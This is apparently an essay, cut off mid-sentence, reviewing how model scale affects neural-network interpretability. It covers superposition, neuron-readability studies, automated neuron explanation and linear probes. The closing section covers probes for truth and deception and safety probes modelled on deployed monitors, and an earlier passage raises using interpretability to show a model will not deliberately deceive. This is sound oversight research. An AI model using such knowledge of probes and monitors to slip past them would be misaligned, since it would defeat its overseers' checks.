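# Whether neural networks become easier or harder to interpret as they grow

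## What it means to interpret a network, and how size could change it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not what the network learns, and the finished parameters have no labels explaining what they do. Interpretability is the attempt to examine a network's internals to work out what it has learned and how it produces its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

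It is not obvious that larger networks are harder to interpret. Some arguments imply that a network's internal structure becomes cleaner as it grows, others that it becomes unmanageable, and the two camps often measure different things.

### Activations, neurons and features

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the input. The length of the list is the layer's width, d, and the activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. The width is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 12,288 in the largest version of GPT-3, from 2020. Both are transformers, the design behind most current language models. In a transformer, a vector called the residual stream runs through the whole network at each position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. For the text "The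 Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at the last word starts out holding little more than the word "in". An early layer might add that a place name should follow, a later layer might add that the place is Paris, and the end of the network turns the sum into a prediction.

A neuron is one entry of an activation at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The standard example, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each entry separately, single entries sometimes correspond to something recognisable. For example, the image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The entries of the residual stream have no special status, so there is little reason to expect any single one to be meaningful.

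Researchers therefore talk about features, properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the current vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were reluctant to limit features to properties people understand, since a network might detect a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed. They leaned towards calling a feature any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition includes a guess about scale, that features would no longer have to share neurons if a network had enough of them.

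The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, but a network can store more than d features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap of two arrows of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five,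 with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its inactive neighbours read 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero removes these false signals and leaves the active feature at 0.69. This method fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together, because the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 while the two active ones read 0.19 each. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active at the same time.

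Two tools recur throughout the literature. A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To test whether a model registers French, for example, a researcher collects its activations on French and English sentences and fits the weighted sum of activation entries that best separates the two languages. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without a property chosen in advance, to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called latents, in a large dictionary. A dictionary for a layer of width 768 might hold 16,384 latents, with 50 active on any one word. At the word "Paris", one of the 50 might respond to capital cities and another to France. Training doesn't label the latents, so a person or another model has to guess what each one means from the texts that activate it.

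### Detection, coverage and understanding

People who ask whether larger models are harder to interpret may mean any of three things, and each may have a different answer.

Detection is whether a researcher can read a concept chosen beforehand off the activations. Researchers usually score it with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Coverage is how much of the activation, or of the computation, the tool accounts for. For an SAE, researchers usually report the reconstruction error, which is the share of the activation's variance that the SAE fails to rebuild. Understanding is whether a person can make sense of what the tool has found.

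A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A successful probe ranks near the bottom because it shows only that the information is present. The claim to have explained the computation ranks near the top, and it requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. A latent can have a clear verbal description and still play no part in what the network does. Shi and colleagues also cite a control in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Latents that are easy to describe are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

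Which measure matters depends on the job. A monitor for one known danger needs detection. Elhage and colleagues had a more demanding use in mind, showing that a model will never deliberately deceive. That requires coverage, because a researcher would need to list every feature. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the mismatch between human and AI concepts as one challenge, and the difficulty of scaling feature interpretation and circuit discovery as two more. (A circuit is a set of connected features or components that produces a behaviour.) Detection could improve in a larger model while coverage and understanding get worse. For example, "this statement is false" might be easier to detect in the larger model, but the model might also hold ten times as many other features, some with no human name.

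### Two consequences of width

The case for larger models being cleaner starts from how much two unrelated features overlap if each is a random arrow of length 1 in d dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first arrow lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first entry of the second arrow. The squares of that arrow's d entries sum to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.009 at 12,288, so unrelated features interfere about a quarter as much in the wider model.

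Careful arrangement cannot reduce the overlap between features much further. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a classical bound implying that, once features far outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap among them is at least about 1/√d. They also measured overlaps in trained models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary item as a feature and compared the rows of the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as expected from the geometry.

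I would not rely too heavily on a vocabulary matrix, because a vocabulary has a fixed number of entries.

Nobody knows how many features there are in the middle layers, and a wider model can represent more. Liu and colleagues also observe that developers seem to have increased depth more than width between 70 and 700 billion parameters, so any benefit from greater width should taper off at the largest sizes.

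The 1/√d figure is also only a baseline because it assumes unrelated features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows in small models that when features tend to occur together, overlap between them can reinforce the signal. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about related concepts and traces it to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who attributed a network's ability to generalise to such overlap. Some of the overlap that a wider model could remove is therefore useful.

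The same geometry supports the opposite conclusion, because the number of nearly orthogonal features that can fit grows exponentially with the width d. The chance that two random arrows overlap by more than a tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). N arrows form about N²/2 pairs, so a set in which no pair overlaps by more than ε exists if N is below roughly exp(dε²/4).

| | d = 768 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
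| Typical overlap of two random directions | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Typical interference from 50 other active features, √(50/d) | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Directions that certainly fit with every overlap below 0.2 | about 2,200 | about 10⁵³ |

No network will use 10⁵³ features, so the last row shows only how many could fit. How many a network can use depends on how many are active at once. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a capacity that is exponential in d/k, where k is the number of features active at once. If k stays fixed as the model widens, capacity grows exponentially with width. Elhage and colleagues instead fixed the fraction of features active on each input, so k rose with the total number of features. In their toy networks, doubling the width only doubled the number of features learned.

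Computing with features also takes more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Going from 768 neurons to 12,288 raises that ceiling about 180-fold, which gives an interpreter much more to study but is far below the exponential figure for storage. By their analysis, a network's parameter count is a good estimate of the number of features it computes.

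*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that widening the toy model first lets it represent more features, then lets it represent them more cleanly. Below a critical width, the network represents only some of the features, and widening it adds others. Above that width, every feature has a direction, and further widening reduces the error. Whether a language model is above or below its critical width depends on how many useful features text contains, which nobody has counted. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would fade with enough scale, continue to involve a constant fraction of the features, or increase.

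### Olah's curve

Geometry leaves out the person doing the interpreting. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) presents a well-known guess about how well people can understand models as they get stronger. In the post, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives his understanding of the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later co-authored *Toy Models of Superposition*. The post plots interpretability against the strength of the model. On this view, very simple models are clear, as in a linear regression, where one can read the coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisp, a trend Olah thought he saw in image classifiers. Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become alien,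 and interpretability falls again.

Hubinger suspected that the final fall in interpretability happens only because the human inspecting the network has no help. He thought interpretability might keep rising, or level off at a high level, with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person working with AI assistance. That may be right, but the person would then depend on the assistant's account of concepts they could not check directly.

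Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the curve has a confused middle. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he pointed out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models had proved very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might belong to the clear beginning of the curve, with current large models still in the valley. This reply defends the curve but makes it harder to test, because any model that is hard to interpret can be placed in the valley.

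Olah then told readers not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". He still saw some pattern. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, adding one hidden layer makes it very hard, and larger image models get gradually easier. But he called these observations unsystematic and offered several possible explanations, including that small models overfit their data, that larger ones have less superposition, and that the pattern is specific to vision. For language models, he thought superposition was the main factor, because their features are typically much sparser.

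A commenter on the same post suggested that the problem was the vertical axis. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. As models grow, the amount of capability people understand could rise while its share of the total falls towards zero. Nanda's observation fits the share, and Olah's optimism about the middle stretch could still be right about the amount.

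### What to hold fixed

Any comparison of interpretability across sizes measures the interpretability tool along with each model. Suppose a researcher fits linear probes on 5,000 labelled sentences. At width 12,288 the probe has more weights than there are examples, so it can generally separate them perfectly under any labelling. At width 768 it can almost never do so if the labels are random. The wider model will therefore look more interpretable on the training sentences, whatever it represents. Testing on held-out sentences removes the crudest form of this error, but accuracy still depends on the probe as well as the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed also training the probe on a task with arbitrary labels, which it can learn only through its own capacity, and measuring how much better it does on the real task. A comparison across sizes needs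 this check at every size.

SAEs tend to introduce the opposite bias, making the larger model look harder to interpret. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is 21 times the width of the smaller model but only 1.3 times that of the larger. If the larger model has more features, an SAE of the same size will leave more of its activations unexplained, and a reader could blame the model when the SAE is too small. Fixing the number of latents active at once raises the same problem. So does fixing the time people spend reading latents, since someone with time to read 200 covers 1.2% of a dictionary of 16,384 but about 0.001% of one with 16 million.

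The tool's training data has to grow as well. A feature that occurs once in a billion words will probably be missing from a sample of 100 million, and if it is, even a very wide dictionary can't learn it. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) analyses a similar problem in ordinary model training, where features missing from the training data can dominate the error. In the paper's model, the number of features seen at least once grows more slowly than the data. If the j-th most common feature occurs with frequency 1/j², seeing twice as many features takes four times as much data. SAEs also learn from a finite sample of rare events, though the paper's result is not about them.

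Comparisons across model sizes can hold different things fixed, and no single choice is correct. Fixing the budget for the interpretation tool shows what a laboratory will get for the same money on a bigger model. Increasing the budget in proportion to the model tests whether interpretation keeps pace. It is more informative to fix the quality of the result, say at 10% reconstruction error, and measure how large a dictionary, how much data and how much human reading are needed to reach it at each model size. If the cost of these grows more slowly than the cost of training the model, interpretation becomes cheaper relative to training, even as its total cost rises.

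## Single neurons in image classifiers and small language models

The most direct way to study a network is to take one neuron at a time, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and look for what they have in common. This method needs no dictionary or labelled data, and it works the same way on small and large networks. Researchers have used it to compare vision models, first with human judges and later with a program instead. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to do the same for language models.

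### A guessing task for nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, turned the method into a test that people could fail. A participant saw nine images that activate a neuron strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new images appeared in the middle, and the participant picked the one that seemed likely to activate the neuron more. Someone with no idea what the neuron responds to would be right half the time. In one version the reference images were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. In the other they were synthetic images, produced by a program that adjusts the pixels to push the neuron's activation to an extreme. (In a convolutional network, a "neuron" here means a channel, which is one detector applied at every position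 in the image.)

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million images from the web. The team drew about 84 neurons at random from each model, 767 in all, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

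With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs scored somewhat lower. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no visible effect on the photograph scores. With synthetic references, people did worse on the more accurate models.

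A score of 80% overstates how interpretable all of these models are, because the two images in the middle came from the extremes of each neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Participants had learned how a neuron behaves at its peak, which is a small part of its behavior. A neuron's score on the easier version also did not reliably predict its score on the harder one.

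The study is also a limited test of the effect of size. ConvNeXt-B has only 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and the two differ in almost every other respect. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, and its weights were not public. The team thought such a model was unlikely to change the result, but they were extrapolating from smaller models.

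Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found that participants can succeed at this task by elimination, without understanding the neuron. If the weakly activating references show corn and one of the middle images also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's activation range, which carry almost no information about what the neuron detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

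The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the most each model could have gained over its baseline also differs, at 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for the transformer, and both gained about 57% of that maximum. The safest reading is that differences of a few points between models in the 2023 study mean little, whichever model they favor. The study found no large benefit from scale, and that result holds after correcting for the baselines, at least for the two models that Colin and colleagues checked.

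### GoogLeNet against 835 models

Human judges are too expensive for a wide comparison. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced them with a program built on DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two middle images q, the program computes Δ(q), the average similarity of q to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If q⁺ is the correct answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the predicted chance of a correct choice is

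p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of the human results. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

The program's scores closely matched the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single neurons. Noise in the human data limits the single-neuron correlation to about 0.82. The team also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. However, because Δ includes similarity to the weakly activating references, the program can succeed by elimination, as people can.

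Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored the readability of more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less readable neurons, with a correlation of about −0.5. The most readable neurons scored about the same across models. The models differed mainly in their least readable neurons, and some had a large group that scored close to chance.

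Two further results suggest that something other than size makes the more accurate models harder to read. Within networks, relatively wide layers had more readable neurons. This is consistent with extra width reducing superposition, but width and depth tend to go together, and the analysis did not separate them. In a single ResNet-50 followed through training, with a fixed number of parameters, readability jumped during the first pass through the data and then declined over the remaining 99 passes while accuracy improved. The researchers tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to guess from examples.

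Olah gives InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) being clearer than AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, as an example of the rising part of his curve, where stronger models have crisper concepts. GoogLeNet's first place supports his view that its neurons are unusually clear. But GoogLeNet is smaller than AlexNet, which has about 60 million parameters. If Olah is right about the pair, the comparison suggests that better networks are clearer, but gives no reason to expect the same of larger ones. The trend also didn't continue, since every classifier in the set that is more accurate than GoogLeNet ranked below it. The curve could still hold if it peaks at GoogLeNet and later models have alien concepts, but the results from training a single ResNet-50 make complexity a simpler explanation.

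Some evidence supports Olah's view. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses the images that activate each neuron to score how clear its concept looks and whether it responds to several concepts. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored as less interpretable, and so did vision transformers. For convolutional networks, this conflicts with the negative correlation across 835 models. The measures and the sets of models differ, so it is hard to know how much of the conflict is real.

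Colin and colleagues' own experiment compares sizes more cleanly, though only for one pair of models. They avoided the elimination problem by asking people either to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active or to describe the feature in words. They also tested SAE latents instead of neurons. Two of their six vision transformers, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images, and ViT-B is twice as wide as ViT-S. Each SAE had ten times as many latents as its model had dimensions, so ViT-B's SAE had twice as many latents as ViT-S's. People scored 86 for clicking in the right place with ViT-B's features and 80.3 with ViT-S's, where 50 is chance. Their descriptions also agreed with each other slightly more for ViT-B, but fitted the images no better.

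The other four models were newer foundation models, trained for general use and similar in size to ViT-B. They scored between 71 and 79.7 on the clicking task, so the kind of training mattered at least as much as doubling the width. Features active in a small region of the image were easier to understand than diffuse ones, which may explain much of the gap. Colin and colleagues also report that readability is uncorrelated with performance on tasks such as classification. Six models are too few to show this, because a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, about what the larger study found.

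In the same study, people were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on both clicking and agreement. People's sense of how well they understand a feature can therefore be a misleading guide to interpretability.

### Looking for a concept's neuron

The effect of size is easier to study in language models, because developers release families of models that differ in little else. One is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.

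"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reversed the approach of the vision studies by starting with a concept and looking for neurons that represent it. It used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k neurons. An ordinary probe on a layer of 2,048 neurons can use all of them, so its success is little evidence of where the information is. If a probe with k = 1 succeeds, a single neuron tracks the concept. If the probe fails at k = 1 but succeeds at k = 10, the information is spread over several neurons.

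Choosing the neurons is difficult because there are about 300 trillion ways to pick 5 from 2,048, too many to try in practice. For the comparisons across sizes, Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the concept. They then trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest, and repeated this from k = 256 down to k = 1. For small k they also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set.

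They scored each probe on held-out text by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really have the concept) with recall (the share of examples with the concept that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

To find neurons that detect French, the researchers took passages from European Parliament proceedings in several languages, averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, and fitted one-neuron probes to pick out the French passages. They found neurons that are active on French text and almost inactive on other text. Averaging could make a neuron that responds only to French nouns look like one that responds to French in general, so they then recorded these neurons' activations on every word. Finally, they ablated a neuron by setting it to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the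 70-million-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The larger model has more than 40 times as many neurons (about 524,000, compared with 12,000), and the damage was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that a neuron can stay easy to interpret while its contribution shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the network. In the previous section's terms, detection is as good in the larger model, but coverage per neuron is much worse.

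Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in ten categories. On average, larger models represented them more sparsely, meaning that a probe needed fewer neurons to do well. Individual features behaved quite differently:

- Programming languages and facts about people, such as occupation, became more concentrated in single neurons as models grew.
- Parts of speech and compound words changed little.
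- Some of the simplest features of plain text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

The researchers suggest that two processes are at work. Larger models learn more rare features, so a fact about a person may get its own neuron only above a certain size, whereas even the smallest model has already learned parts of speech. Larger models can also divide a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the larger model, even though each of those neurons has a more precise meaning. Fixed test concepts can therefore make a model look less interpretable because it has become more specific. For this reason, the researchers warn that test sets may not transfer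 well between model sizes.

The evidence is also limited because the largest model was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023, and all seven came from one family. Another limit is that it is very hard to show that a neuron responds to only one thing. The French neuron, for example, is also active on French names in English text. Rare exceptions are harder to catch because they barely affect any average. Looking at a neuron's strongest activations does not solve this. One early-layer neuron in the smallest model responds to the second word of "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Of its top 20 activations in 10 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), 16 were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who read only that list would take it for a neuron that responds to German words.

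### GPT-4 as the reader

A method that begins with chosen concepts leaves out every neuron that matches none of them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, went through the neurons instead and had GPT-4 describe each one. Their subject was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 307,200 neurons. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation such as "words about money".
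2. A separate run of GPT-4 receives only the explanation and new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If the neuron is active only on "dollar" and "salary", predictions from the explanation "words about money" will be close and the score will be near 1. If it is just as active on the names of rivers, the explanation misses half of its behaviour and the score falls.

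Most scores were low. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of one per cent of the total, and described most of these as not very interesting. The technique worked poorly for larger subject models. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) say that scores plummet as the subject model grows. The average score rose slowly as explainer models became more capable, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's.

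This result and that of Gurnee and colleagues, who found that larger models have dedicated neurons for more concepts, can both be true. A one-neuron probe succeeds if at least one neuron in the model matches the concept, and a model with 524,000 neurons has many more chances of a match than one with 12,000. Bills and colleagues averaged over neurons, most of which may match no concept that anyone would name. Suppose the smaller model has clean neurons for 100 familiar concepts and the larger one has them for 1,000. The larger model then has ten times as many clean neurons, but their share of all neurons is 0.2% instead of 0.8%.

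It is less clear why the scores fall. Neurons in a larger model might respond to more unrelated things, to one thing too subtle for a short phrase, or to something people have no word for. OpenAI lists all of these among the limitations of its method. GPT-4 might also have understood the neuron but predicted its activations badly, since its predictions also fell short of human ones. Any of these could produce a low score, and only some would mean that the subject model is hard to understand.

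OpenAI suggested depth as an explanation, since larger models have more layers and later layers may be harder to explain. Scores did fall from early to late layers within GPT-2 XL, and Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar decline in BERT, an older language model, using a different explanation method. But in the survey of 835 vision models, readability dipped early and then rose over most of a network's depth, so depth does not make neurons harder to read in general.

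Part of the decline in language models may come from the method. Gurnee and colleagues found that superposition is greatest in the early layers of Pythia, and the "Schönhe" neuron shows that such a neuron can seem to respond to only one thing when judged by its top activations. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from top activations alone, and many of the scores are also based partly or wholly on strongly activating text. Early-layer scores could therefore be too high, which would make the decline with depth look steeper than it is. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

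How much the trend matters for future models depends on whether explainers improve fast enough to offset the growth of their subjects. Explainers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the same procedure would probably give higher scores today than in 2023, but this does not remove the decline with subject size. A laboratory will usually want to explain its newest model with a model of about the same strength. The 2023 trends suggest that scores would fall as both models became stronger, because scores rose only slowly with better explainers but dropped steeply with larger subjects.

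### Better descriptions and better tests

Later work has mostly criticized the scoring. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adds a causal test. Given the text "The year after 2005 is", a model should continue with 2006. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it takes for a different year should change the answer to match. In an audit of the GPT-4 explanations, even the few with the highest scores were far from faithful.

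Bills and colleagues had proposed their own causal test, which replaces a neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. The test took a lot of compute, so they relied mainly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Automated explainers can now also run experiments. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, gives a language model tools for experimenting on a vision model. It can look at the images that activate a neuron, guess what the neuron responds to, generate or edit images to test the guess, and revise it. If a neuron responds to dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can remove the grass. This addresses the problem of reading only top activations, because the system can look for counterexamples. On artificial neurons whose correct description was known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an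 earlier automated method and marginally preferred them to human ones.

Researchers have also examined the tests. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) concerns structural shortcuts in the scoring data, which are regularities that could let a scorer do well without using the explanation. For instance, if the active word always came near the end of a test passage, a scorer could rely on position alone. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses human judges to compare description methods on ImageNet models, and finds mostly similar trends in a few layers each of a ResNet and a vision transformer.

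These changes don't show whether models become easier or harder to interpret as they grow, because they compare description methods and not models of increasing size. The larger change has been from describing neurons to describing SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies automated explanation to millions of these latents, on the view that neurons were the wrong unit.

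### Why an unreadable neuron proves little

Suppose a measures how strongly a text is French and b measures how strongly it is about law. One neuron has activation 2a + b and another has a + 2b. Both neurons respond to French and to law, so a person who looks at only one will see a confusing mixture of the two properties. A person who looks at both can separate them, because twice the first activation minus the second is 3a, and twice the second minus the first is 3b.

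Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in Pythia. Three neurons in the same layer respond to the phrase "social security" but mostly not to the two words when they appear apart. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so none of them reliably indicates "social security" by itself. But the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, and when the researchers added the three activations together, the total separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words they observed. Bills and colleagues' method would give each of these neurons a poor score, and the average score would make the layer look hard to interpret.

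Bills and colleagues tried to address this by searching for directions to explain instead of using individual neurons. They began with a random direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched the predictions more closely. After several rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore contains directions that GPT-4 can describe well, and the low neuron scores are partly a result of examining individual neurons.

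The comparison overstates the difference because the search optimised directions for the score that the researchers reported, whereas the neurons were not optimised for it. A direction found this way may also be easy to describe even though the model never uses it.

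## Linear probes for truth and deception in small and large models

OpenAI searched GPT-2 XL for any direction that GPT-4 could describe. A linear probe instead looks for a property that a researcher has chosen. Unlike a k-sparse probe, it can use any number of neurons, so it can succeed on a layer where no single neuron is readable.

### Training a probe and checking it

Suppose the property is falsehood. A researcher feeds the model thousands of sentences such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps", which is false. For each sentence the researcher saves the activation h at the last token of one layer. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b, so that

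p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for false sentences and near 0 for true ones. The finished probe is just a direction, w, and a threshold. The researcher repeats this at several layers, keeps the best, and measures AUROC on sentences that played no part in training.

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting only the wording of a text, because activations also encode the words themselves. If the harmful requests in a dataset mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, a probe that detects weapons will score as well as one that detects harm. The simplest check is to train a second classifier on word counts alone. Wu and Wei (2026) did this for 14 public safety datasets in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, and the word-count classifiers scored between 0.70 and 1.00.

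To address this, they built datasets from minimal pairs, such as a true and a false sentence that differ only in the few words that make one of them false. In the pair about Bruce Darnell, the false answer, "United States Marine Corps", is correct for somebody else, so the phrase also appears in true sentences and a probe can't rely on it alone. A probe can separate the pair only if the model has stored something about Darnell. The control isn't perfect. One group of test sentences is about people's given names, and the right answer often resembles the name already in the sentence (Genichi Kawakami's is "Gen'ichi"). A classifier that sees only the text scores 0.85 on that group. Wu and Wei also didn't run control tasks with arbitrary labels, the check that the 2019 work on control tasks proposed.

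### Truth, place and time

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) helped establish that abstract properties have linear directions in language models. Marks and Tegmark studied true and false statements in several sizes of one model family. They introduced the mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, with no fitting required. They concluded from visualisations, probes and causal experiments that language models represent truth linearly "at scale".

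The other study, Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), used Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places and other entities through each model, saved the residual stream at the last token of the name, and predicted coordinates or dates from it. Because these targets are numbers and not categories, they used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W to minimise

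‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, to keep the probe from memorising its examples. The probes predict place and time more accurately in the larger models, as Wu and Wei note in their comparison with earlier work. Three sizes from one family show a trend, but they are too few to establish how quickly accuracy improves with size.

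*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a truth direction should form. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it represents whether the passage is true or false. The researchers built a one-layer transformer that learns this way. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later began to separate true from false along a line. If large models behave similarly, a truth direction should sharpen as training goes on, and may be missing from models that have learned facts but not yet learned to separate true statements from false ones.

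### How probe error falls with size and labels

Wu and Wei supply the rate that the earlier studies lacked. They probed 20 base models, meaning models without later training as assistants, from five families:

- Qwen2.5, seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters
- Qwen3.5, four sizes from 0.8 to 9 billion
- Gemma-4, four sizes up to 31 billion
- Ministral-3, three sizes from 3 to 14 billion
- OLMo-3, at 7 and 32 billion.

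For each model, they trained probes on between 32 and a million labelled examples. One type of probe reads the last token at a single layer. The other, which they call CC++, scores every token using all layers at once and takes the highest smoothed score, following a design for monitoring deployed products. They report the probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random negative example above a random positive one.

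With a million labels, the CC++ error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The seven points lie close to a power law,

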